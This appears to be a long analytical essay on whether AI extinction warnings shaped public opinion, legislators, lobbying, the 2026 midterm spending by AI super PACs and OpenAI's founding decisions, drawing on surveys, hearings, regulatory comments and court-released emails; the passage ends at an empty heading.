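The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer date makes a warning more effective. In a March 2024 experiment with 2,440 American adults, they told three groups that experts expected "transformative AI", able to replace workers from software engineers to nurses, in 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group got no date. According to the abstract, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss, and they did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Together, the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

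Publicity from Menon's university was inconsistent on this point. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later says that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* also reports that the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one. According to the abstract, hearing a forecast had a small effect, and a nearer date added nothing. The significant result for 2060 alone does not show that distant dates frighten people more, because two groups may not differ significantly from each other even when only one differs significantly from the control group.

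Menon and Zhang suspect that people found a forecast of 2060 more believable than one of 2026. Some later evidence supports them. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compared predictions of when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median member of the public expected this in 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. But *Public opinion on AI safety* summarises surveys by the Sentience Institute, a research group, in which the median American in 2023 expected AI with "general intelligence" within two years and superintelligence within five. Someone who already expected this would learn nothing alarming from a forecast of 2026. The date could therefore be ineffective because people disbelieved it or because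 they already agreed with it, and the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

Menon and Zhang's result is some evidence that the predicted date itself does not change how the public reacts. But Marcus's complaint about short timelines concerns defence officials, who may react differently because they have budgets to spend and rivals to watch. The experiment was also about jobs, so it cannot show how people respond to a predicted date for human extinction.

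A bigger experiment on job losses did change what people wanted from politicians. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, some of whom read a statement about automation and AI by an invented politician. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. A statement that balanced good and bad effects raised it by 4 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

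Menon and Zhang asked about particular policies, and on those Battiston and colleagues found no clear pattern either, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Even the optimistic statement slightly increased support for redistribution. It seems easier to persuade people that somebody should do something about AI than to persuade them to support a specific measure, which is what a campaign for a specific law has to do.

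Battiston and colleagues also offered participants a real Change.org petition. About 43% said they would sign one, and about 3% did. Most experiments on AI messages measure only what people say they would do. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced people's willingness to sign by around three points, so a politician who raises the subject may discourage some of the people he hopes to mobilise.

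Policy views can also change without any increase in fear. In an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024, *Rage Against the Machine*) had some participants use generative AI. Those who did came to like it more and felt no more at risk from it, but they became more supportive of progressive social policy. If that result holds up, some of the growth in demand for government action could come from the spread of AI products rather than from warnings.

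### Legislators, China and military AI

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested an extinction warning on legislators or their staff. The closest study dates from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to send each of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story about AI, others offered expert information, and a control email only described the think tank. The researchers counted who clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar. Expert information increased this engagement by 28% and stories by 34%.

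*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes two of the email subjects: growing competition between the United States and China, and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Emails about economic and geopolitical issues did no better than those about ethical and social ones. This is mild evidence against the view that lawmakers pay attention to AI only when somebody mentions China. But clicking takes little commitment, and the percentages are relative to the control email, so if few legislators clicked on that one, an increase of a third amounts to few people.

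Getting legislators to answer follow-up questions is even harder. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey emailed to the same population in December 2021. Only 129 offices answered (about 2%). The survey found broad support for AI rules in both parties at that time, and the paper's case studies suggest that the room for agreement shrank as lobbying became better organised and the proposed rules became tougher. A more recent survey, described in the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), found that 57% of congressional aides wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules. Neither survey can show what formed these opinions.

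On race framing the main experiment is also old. Zhang and the political scientist Allan Dafoe published it in 2019, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gives the details. All the participants, who were American, read that the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. Some then read a short article with one of three arguments:

- A national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China.
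- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and appealed to the common good of humanity.

Only Musk's warning had a clear effect. It caused a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. A warning from a famous AI pessimist therefore made people less supportive of an arms race, the opposite of what the adoption claim implies. I would give this result little weight, though, because Hawking's article described the same danger and had little effect.

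The difference may come from the speaker, the wording or chance. The official's call to outrun China also had little effect, but everyone, including the control group, had just read about an arms race, so the experiment could not measure the effect of hearing about one. No recent study seems to have repeated the experiment.

The best recent evidence on military AI is a January 2026 survey without random assignment. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI. The uses ranged from decision support that harms nobody to weapons that kill without human control, which were the least popular in every country. People who saw more benefits in AI were much more supportive of its military use, and so were people with hawkish views on foreign policy. People who saw more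 risk in AI were also more supportive, though the researchers had predicted the opposite.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may see AI's risks as a reason their country needs the technology, which is close to Mock's complaint about the Pentagon. Another possibility is that people who see great benefits or great risks in AI believe it is powerful, and want their army to have powerful technology. The survey cannot show that a warning would make anyone more supportive, since a general sense that the world is dangerous could cause both worry about AI and support for military AI.

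### Surveys before and after an event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a much larger change than any headline produced. In March 2026, Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then raised counterarguments in a conversation with him, and the audience asked questions. The event lasted about an hour. Audience members estimated before and after it how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two answers could be matched, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

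The median makes the change look bigger than it was, because people chose among seven ranges and the median answer moved up by one range. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most, by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

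The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Their median estimate was already 50% before the talk, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who filled in the first survey did not fill in the second, perhaps because some were unimpressed and left. The speaker also co-wrote the study, and attendees may have wanted to agree with him after listening to him for an hour. The very small p-values show that the changes were unlikely to be random, but they don't explain why people's answers changed.

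Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the FLI letter asking for a pause all came out between the two surveys, and the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared while the second was under way. The two samples also contained different officials, so some of the change could reflect who answered. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences from those months.

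The officials' other answers make it harder to attribute their increased support for regulation to fear. Warnings are supposed to work by making people expect worse outcomes, but the officials' expectations about AI's effects, including surveillance, misinformation and war between great powers, did not change significantly between 2022 and 2023. Their support for specific policies did not change significantly either. The questions about AI's effects did not cover extinction, so they could have missed a new fear of it. A simpler possibility is that many officials had barely seen AI in 2022 and had no firm view on regulating it, then formed one after trying it by 2023.

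### Polls and slow changes of opinion

In current polls, Americans are wary of AI and fairly willing to restrain it. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 poll in which most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists' organisations that wants such rules. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, however, reports that the public broadly shares the White House's view of AI as a race. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

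These results conflict less than they seem to, because RAND asked how important leadership was, while Change Research made people choose between leadership and safety. Many people want both and will say so if the poll lets them. Zhang and Dafoe had found the same pattern years earlier, with support for military investment almost unrelated to support for cooperation with China. Either side of the debate can therefore commission an honest poll that supports its position.

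Americans have also become more pessimistic about AI. In the Sentience Institute's surveys, concern was significantly higher in 2023 than in 2021, and 63% of Americans in 2023 supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026) reports yearly surveys by Public First, a polling company, on whether AI would make things better or worse for society. In 2024, 39% of Americans said better and 34% said worse. The figures were 40% and 36% in 2025, and the answers in 2026 were more pessimistic. Much of the worry concerns daily life. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in 2026 that 41% of employed Americans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, and that 49% opposed new data centres in their area.

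Survey experiments measure the effect of one more warning on people who have already heard many, which is part of why opinion can move even though single messages have little effect. By 2024 even a control group had lived through a year of news about AI and extinction. Claims that warnings changed public opinion concern the combined effect of all of them, which can be large even when one more adds little, if the first few have most of the effect. The larger changes among newcomers at Harvard fit this pattern, but they are weak support for it because there was no control group. One more warning would also have little effect if warnings had never done anything, so the experiments cannot establish that the total effect is large.

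Over several years, people also use AI products, see colleagues lose work, and hear from politicians they trust what people like them are supposed to think. Any of these could change poll results even without warnings about extinction.

Experiments on isolated individuals also don't measure how opinions spread from person to person. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, describes this happening among British politicians in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The group says early supporters introduced it to colleagues, meetings became easier to get, and more than 100 parliamentarians eventually backed its campaign. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes an amendment, co-sponsored by 11 MPs, that would require the government to report on superintelligence as a possible cause of a security emergency. The briefings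 were not randomly assigned, and politicians who agree to a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the argument than those who decline. ControlAI could have randomly chosen whom to approach first and compared them with the rest a few months later. But if supporters persuade their colleagues, some politicians still waiting for a briefing would already have heard the argument, and the comparison would understate the effect of the briefings.

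## Interviews, hearings, public comments and lobbying records

Politicians also hear about AI directly from companies and campaigners who lobby them. Most of these conversations are private, but participants can describe them afterwards, and governments publish transcripts of hearings, comments on proposed rules and the names of political donors. If extinction warnings won AI companies access to policymakers or influence over policy, there should be some evidence of it in these accounts and records.

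### Interviews with policy experts

Kevin Wei, a policy fellow at the research organisation RAND, conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* in January and February 2024, less than a year after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, campaign groups and a charitable foundation. He did not approach anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI.

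Wei gave the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, which includes lobbying, private meetings and dinners, came up in 13, and influence through universities in 10. Only four experts thought political donations were already important, though a fifth expected them to become so.

Interviewees said companies told officials that regulation could lose the United States an arms race with China or come at the expense of innovation. Some companies defended open-source models as an engine of growth. One researcher described companies promoting engineers who say that anybody who really understands AI knows not to be afraid of it. The paper does not report any interviewee tying these arguments to extinction warnings.

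The experts' comments on voluntary safety policies give the critics' charge a little support. One example was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's precautions to how dangerous its models become. A think-tank executive thought that announcements of this kind in effect set the agenda for regulation. Since the policy is about catastrophic risks, a company that publishes one may be shaping the rules by warning of those risks. Another interviewee, who studies AI ethics, complained that the attention to generated text and images let police, military and surveillance uses go unnoticed. This resembles the distraction hypothesis, but with chatbots as the distraction instead of extinction risk.

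The absence of extinction warnings from the experts' answers is limited evidence, because Wei's questions concerned companies' goals and methods, and people tend to answer from the list they are given. An expert who believed that frightening predictions had helped OpenAI gain access to policymakers could have put this under agenda-setting, or under the status of company leaders, which seven experts mentioned. Agenda-setting was mentioned by 15 of the 17 experts, but that figure does not measure how much of it occurred or whether it worked.

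Most interviewees did not believe that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the companies had. Only three discussed companies using policy to hold back competitors, which is the motive Andreessen attributes to the large companies. One of the three, an economist, thought such barriers were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer, however, thought a large company might want its existing practices written into law so that its competitors would have to match them.

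### A hundred news articles

Experts may remember selectively. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues used news reports instead of experts' recollections, and counted 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 articles.

The team drew 25 of the articles at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private discussion forum. The other 75 came from the news agency Reuters. The team searched Google News for articles about AI policy from around the time of four events between late 2023 and early 2025: the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results. The team kept only Reuters articles with certain words in the title, narrowed these to 181 by hand, and sampled the 75 from those.

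Two people read each article and marked which of 27 mechanisms it described. At first, their labels matched exactly for 21 articles and didn't overlap at all for 35. They then discussed every disagreement until they agreed or dropped the label, so another pair of readers might well have reached a noticeably different total from 249.

The term "capture mechanism" can also be misleading. An article about a company that broke copyright or privacy law counts as an instance, even if no official changed a decision. Law-breaking and disputed readings of the law were the most common category after efforts to shape public debate. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs. Lobbying also appeared, unsurprisingly, in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters articles, because the researchers compiled the forum collection from articles about capture.

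The team also noted any argument that an article reported in defence of the industry's conduct. They found such arguments in 49 articles and grouped them into 11 recurring types, none of which is about extinction. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Appeals to the national interest, including talk of an AI race, came third, and arguments about competitiveness came fourth (12).

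This fits what Wei heard, but the method was a poor way to find extinction warnings. To pass the filter, a Reuters headline had to contain one of 17 terms, such as "OpenAI", "CEO", "summit" or "rule". The terms did not include "safety", "risk" or "Anthropic". The readers were also looking for arguments that excuse the industry, and someone who says that AI may kill everyone and needs strict rules is not obviously making one. If an executive did say this, the readers may have filed it under "hyping technologies" or "ethics washing", two of the 27 mechanisms. Still, a quarter of the articles dated from the months around the British summit on AI safety. If companies had regularly used the threat of extinction to argue for lighter rules, some examples would probably have shown up.

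The common arguments in the articles are all reasons to regulate less, and it is hard to see what a company that wants less regulation would have gained by telling officials that its product might end the world.

### Witnesses before the Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach writes that ten of the 16 participants were industry representatives, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses. She labels eight of these (38%) simply as technology industry. Including the three who combined industry with academia or research raises the share to 52%, and including two more who had formerly worked in the industry raises it to 62%.

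Leach exaggerates, even on the widest count, in saying that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the industry. One of the former employees, William Saunders, had left OpenAI and was not there to speak for it. The eight also had varied interests. Altman and Amodei ran frontier AI companies, others came from IBM, Nvidia and Microsoft, and three led smaller firms and testified about election deepfakes.

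All three witnesses at the second hearing had signed one of the well-known appeals of 2023. Amodei had signed the statement on extinction, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had signed the letter asking for a pause. This is good evidence that people who had given warnings had access to policymakers. Two of the three, Bengio and Russell, were professors with no frontier company to promote.

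Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, accepted that superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away", but he dismissed the idea of a pause. "I don't think it's going to happen," he told the second hearing, comparing AI to a gold rush with no rules.

Leach treats this as an example of the belief that technology is inevitable, and concludes that Blumenthal would not consider regulation that slowed AI down. The quotation does not fully support her conclusion. Someone can predict that nobody will pause and still want to regulate, and a senator who complains that a gold rush has too few law enforcers probably wants more of them. The episode does show that a politician can believe a short-timeline warning and reject the remedy that many of the people giving it had asked for. Critics of the warnings fear this kind of response, in which officials remember how powerful AI is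 going to be and forget the request to slow down, although Blumenthal did not ask for faster development either.

Russell's testimony is more awkward for the defenders. He had asked for a pause earlier that year, yet he told the senators that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and called this "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". He may have meant to explain why the companies would find it so hard to stop, but a senator could just as easily have taken it as a reason to make sure the United States built AGI first.

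Leach finds three beliefs that witnesses and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values. She argues that the senators took these beliefs from the industry, but at least one of her examples doesn't follow that order. She quotes William Dally of Nvidia, who said that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker, who used the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Booker could have got the idea from somebody else in the industry, or he could have believed it for years, as many people who have had no contact with lobbyists have.

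Extinction is not one of the three beliefs. But Leach looked for ideas about progress and the public interest, and she does not count how often anyone expressed each belief. The transcripts may therefore contain more about extinction than her themes suggest.

### What state committees wrote down

A committee's report is better evidence than a hearing of what politicians thought worth keeping, since a hearing records what people told them. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, examined the reports of American state committees on AI. They found that 31 states had set up such a committee and that 18 of those had published a report. They compared the risks in these reports with those in a database of 65 research documents.

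Almost half of the research documents (48%) discussed the possibility that AI might pursue its own goals in conflict with human ones, which is the core of most extinction warnings. None of the 18 state reports discussed it. Cyberattacks, weapons and other mass harm appeared in 57% of the research documents and 13% of the reports. The gap was much smaller for discrimination and toxic content, at 70% and 61%. When the committees discussed particular fields, such as health or education, they wrote about the benefits of AI in more depth than the risks.

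This is the most direct evidence available on whether extinction warnings set the agenda for state officials, and it shows that they did not for these committees. Defenders of the warnings therefore cannot credit them with making the committees more careful about uncontrollable AI. Critics who say the warnings distract from other harms also have to explain why many of the committees mentioned bias or misinformation, if only briefly, while none took up extinction risk.

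The committees had narrower jobs than the comparison implies, though. Ten of the reports dealt with how state agencies could use AI, and 11 with economic growth. Legislators can also act on a danger that no committee has mentioned. California's 2023 report is one of the 18, and a year later the state's legislature passed the bill on catastrophic risk that Governor Newsom vetoed.

### Comments on proposed federal rules

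US federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, and consider them before they decide. Critics fear what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture, in which companies submit so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everybody else. AI companies seem well placed to do this, since they know more about their models than any agency does.

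For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 comments from 40 dockets, the public files that agencies keep for proposed rules and requests for information. They used a language model to identify the sources that the comments cited. On a sample also marked by hand, the model found about 90% of the sentences with a citation, and about 18% of the sentences it picked out were wrong.

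If companies were burying the agencies in evidence, their comments should have cited the most. They cited less than every other group except individuals. This is how many sources each group cited compared with businesses, for comments of equal length:

| Who commented | Sources cited, relative to businesses |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
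| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times |

Businesses also relied heavily on websites, citing only about 17 research articles for every 100 websites. Civil society organisations cited more than three times as many research articles as businesses did. Tran and colleagues point out that this fits badly with the companies' own calls for evidence-based policy.

The result complicates the capture account but does not refute it. A company that describes tests of its own model may cite nothing and still give an agency information that nobody else has. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited considerably more than the companies did, especially laws and government documents, so companies may leave that work to them. Companies can also make their case through lobbyists, the press and testimony, so they have less need to cite sources in their comments.

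The paper's title comes from its description of civil society groups as "honest brokers" who widen the range of options that officials consider, whereas businesses argue for one policy. A count of citations cannot establish this, because a campaign group can cite 40 sources that all support the same policy. Some groups also relied heavily on their own publications. Just 38 organisations made more than half of all commenters' citations to their own work, and 13 of them were civil society groups, compared with ten businesses.

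The study also provides little evidence about AI safety advocacy in particular. Its civil society category includes any non-profit with a view on AI, whether its concern is extinction, privacy or too much regulation. The team excluded 10,452 comments of less than two pages, most of them from individuals, so the data would not include a short letter from someone frightened by an extinction warning.

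Tran and colleagues did not measure whether the comments changed any rule, which would have been hard because many of the dockets have not led to one. They cite Alexander Love, who studied 854 federal rules and found that when agencies referred to public comments, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often mention comments to reject them, which helps them defend the rule in court, so even a comment that an agency discusses by name may have had no influence.

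### Lobbyists and sponsored staff

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* cites figures from the watchdog group Public Citizen showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023. Industry had hired 85% of those active in 2023. In Brussels, 77% of the registered meetings about AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year were with industry. A current congressional staffer interviewed for the paper said that companies and their associations lobbied far more than anybody else.

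The increase in 2023 coincided with the best-known extinction warnings, but it also came just after the release of ChatGPT, which gave thousands of companies a reason to care about AI rules regardless of those warnings. Spending would be a better measure than the number of lobbyists, but American disclosure forms give a single total for all the subjects a client lobbies on. Google's total covers antitrust and privacy as well as AI, so the gap between it and a small safety group's budget would mostly reflect Google's other interests.

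Lobbyists may also ask for something different from what their employers say in public. The same paper reports that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. If so, a chief executive's warning and a lobbyist's request could push policy in opposite directions, and a weak law would be better evidence that the request had influence than that the warning did.

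Outside money also pays for people who work inside government. One of Wei's interviewees said that some government roles have no public funding, or need a third party to pay for them, and that companies can provide the money. Politico reported in 2023 that Google and Microsoft were helping to fund congressional staff who worked on AI. Safety donors have also funded staff, including Max Katz, who was placed in Senator Heinrich's office through a fellowship from Open Philanthropy. A former congressional staffer told Wei that an office with more technical expertise is sometimes less likely to pursue the most extreme forms of regulation, whereas critics tend to treat such placements as a way to push for drastic rules.

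Companies can also hire people who already know the politicians. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left to become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Cédric O, a former minister, helped the French company Mistral by lobbying for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have covered it. Neither company needed to warn of extinction to get politicians' attention. Finding out whether sponsored fellows change anything would require comparing offices that got a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but didn't get it.

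### Election money in 2026

By the November 2026 midterm elections, two rival networks had raised around $200 million between them, though few experts in early 2024 had thought donations mattered much. Both networks work mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future began in August 2025. Its largest donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It wants a single set of federal AI rules in place of state laws. The industry and the Trump administration also prefer this, according to Gold (2025) in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. Its rival, Public First, supports candidates who favour stricter oversight. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public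 First, and Anthropic has provided half of its money.

The table's fundraising figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which reviewed election filings in September. Its spending figures and election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published soon after the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races still had no declared winner.

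| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that replace state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The side that wanted stricter rules therefore raised less but spent more. Neither side was among the election's largest spenders. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, and Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million.

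Frontier AI companies or their leaders paid for much of both campaigns, so this was not a contest between people who warn about AI and companies that build it. Altman signed the statement on extinction in 2023, and three years later the president of his company was one of the main donors to the campaign against state AI laws. Anthropic gave about $40 million to the opposing campaign. The filings are consistent with the view, likely to be held by someone who trusts Amodei, that Anthropic was paying for rules that would bind it. They are also consistent with Yandle's theory, which raises the possibility that the rules might bind its competitors more.

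The networks' win rates are a poor measure of their influence. Public First won 59% of its races. Leading the Future won 85%, but it backed plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had hardly any record on AI. Democrats also had a very good year, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that they benefited from public anger at the AI industry and its data centres. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent over $4 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* adds that several Republicans backed by Public First also lost.

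The clearest test of strength was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores had written the state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. Public First spent $15 million to support him, but he lost. In November, Public First helped elect to Congress two other politicians who had written state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel, whose Colorado law is mainly about discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. Public First, which both its supporters and its opponents describe as the AI safety side, thus also paid to help elect a man known for a law about present harms.

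Both networks did most of their direct campaigning in primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises The Intercept's analysis of election filings, which put their combined spending on primaries at $50.7 million. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The Intercept says they held back once they saw how voters felt about AI. The networks may still get what they want from the winners, especially if members of Congress remember what happened to Bores, but election filings would not show this.

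Pro-industry advertising also emphasized themes other than extinction. When Leading the Future (2025) announced its first advertisements, it focused on jobs, economic growth and national security. The advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, did not mention AI. It promised American investment in technology to beat China, a clear example of race framing.

The warnings and safety advocacy may have indirectly helped provoke the industry's campaign against regulation, an effect that neither critics nor defenders usually count. Leading the Future targeted Bores because he supported AI safety rules, and without years of warnings there might have been no such rules for him to support. But the industry also wanted to get rid of state laws on other subjects, such as Colorado's, and might have raised the same money to fight those. Donors have to disclose how much they gave and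 when, but not why, so a filing doesn't show whether the donor feared extinction, China or a law that would cost him money.

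## Warnings in the founding and conduct of AI companies

OpenAI's founders wrote about their reasons for starting the company in early emails, many of which Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company brought into court in 2026. They wrote these emails years before the lawsuit, so they weren't trying to win a legal case. By contrast, much of what people repeat about DeepMind and Anthropic comes from later recollections.

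### DeepMind's first investors

Hassabis approached Thiel for money after the Singularity Summit. According to Landau-Taylor, Thiel was already donating to Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute. Tallinn, who invested in DeepMind in 2011, had learned to fear AI from Yudkowsky's blog posts. Torres writes in Salon that Legg used to post on a mailing list Yudkowsky set up in 2001. The movement that now warns about AI therefore gave DeepMind an introduction and two of its first investors.

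It is less clear that warnings played much of a role. The mailing list's topics included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity", the point at which AI begins to redesign itself. Yudkowsky's circle both promoted AGI and worried about it, so an investor who met Hassabis there might have wanted safety, profit or an exciting future. Neither Torres nor Landau-Taylor quotes a letter or pitch from 2010 that would show which.

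Critics often quote a 2023 Twitter post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which said that Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". Altman added that Yudkowsky might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Torres thinks Altman was partly trolling but basically right. Altman did not found DeepMind, so he was presumably repeating what others had told him about its funding. He did know why he started OpenAI, but he was writing eight years later and was teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted the AI industry shut down.

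### OpenAI's founding emails

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a message Altman sent to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If no one could, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, start a Manhattan Project for AI. A month later he told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to the whole plan.

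Musk, the main early donor, also gave the danger of AI as his reason. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a November 2015 email in which he offered as much of his time as would be useful, even at the expense of SpaceX and Tesla. If he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, he wrote, "then action should follow belief". The evidence for the founding claim is stronger for OpenAI than for the other two companies, because both the founder and the funder wrote down their motive before they acted. The 2015 emails in the compilation do not mention Yudkowsky, but this does not rule out his influence, since people often forget to credit whoever first gave them an idea.

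The danger OpenAI's founders discussed most was that Google would control AI. Musk wanted to call the new lab "Freemind", to contrast with what he saw as DeepMind's plan for one mind to rule everything. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". His co-founders Brockman and Sutskever told him in 2017 that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they feared he could become the dictator. In the race model's terms, the founders combined a belief in the danger with a great deal of enmity.

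Fear also shaped their plans for running the lab. In October 2015 Altman proposed a safety board that would be a "second key" before the lab released anything dangerous. In November he planned bylaws requiring the directors to approve the release of any technology that might threaten humanity. He was less eager to press for outside rules. He and Musk had discussed a public letter on regulation, but Altman preferred to publish it after the lab was going, when he thought more people would support it. A cynical explanation is that he wanted to start before the rules arrived, but he may also have thought, correctly, that politicians would listen more to someone who was building AI.

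OpenAI intensified competition almost immediately. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000.

Weeks later Musk forwarded an objection from Hassabis, who thought OpenAI's promise to share its research was "actually very dangerous". Hassabis linked to a post on Slate Star Codex, the blog of Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI risk. Sutskever summarised for his colleagues the post's argument that if AI improves very suddenly, and a safe version is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps any unscrupulous person with enough computers. He accepted that OpenAI should share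 less as it got closer to AGI, but thought sharing was right for now, partly because it attracted recruits. Musk agreed. Hassabis had a commercial interest in discouraging a rival, but the founders still accepted his safety argument as a reason to share less later.

By 2017 OpenAI's founders were mostly worried about money. OpenAI (2024) published a message from July 2017 in which Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI teams, had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. OpenAI had 600. He thought computers might be fast enough in as little as four years for a real chance of "waking up to AGI" once somebody had found the right algorithm. He used this forecast to argue for more chips, more staff and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. Nine days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI as "another reason to change course", and Brockman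 replied that they would need a for-profit company from 2018.

Sutskever's forecast was private and included no warning of extinction, but he did use a short timeline as a reason to hurry. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and it published them to show that Musk had also wanted a for-profit company.

### What the founders said in court

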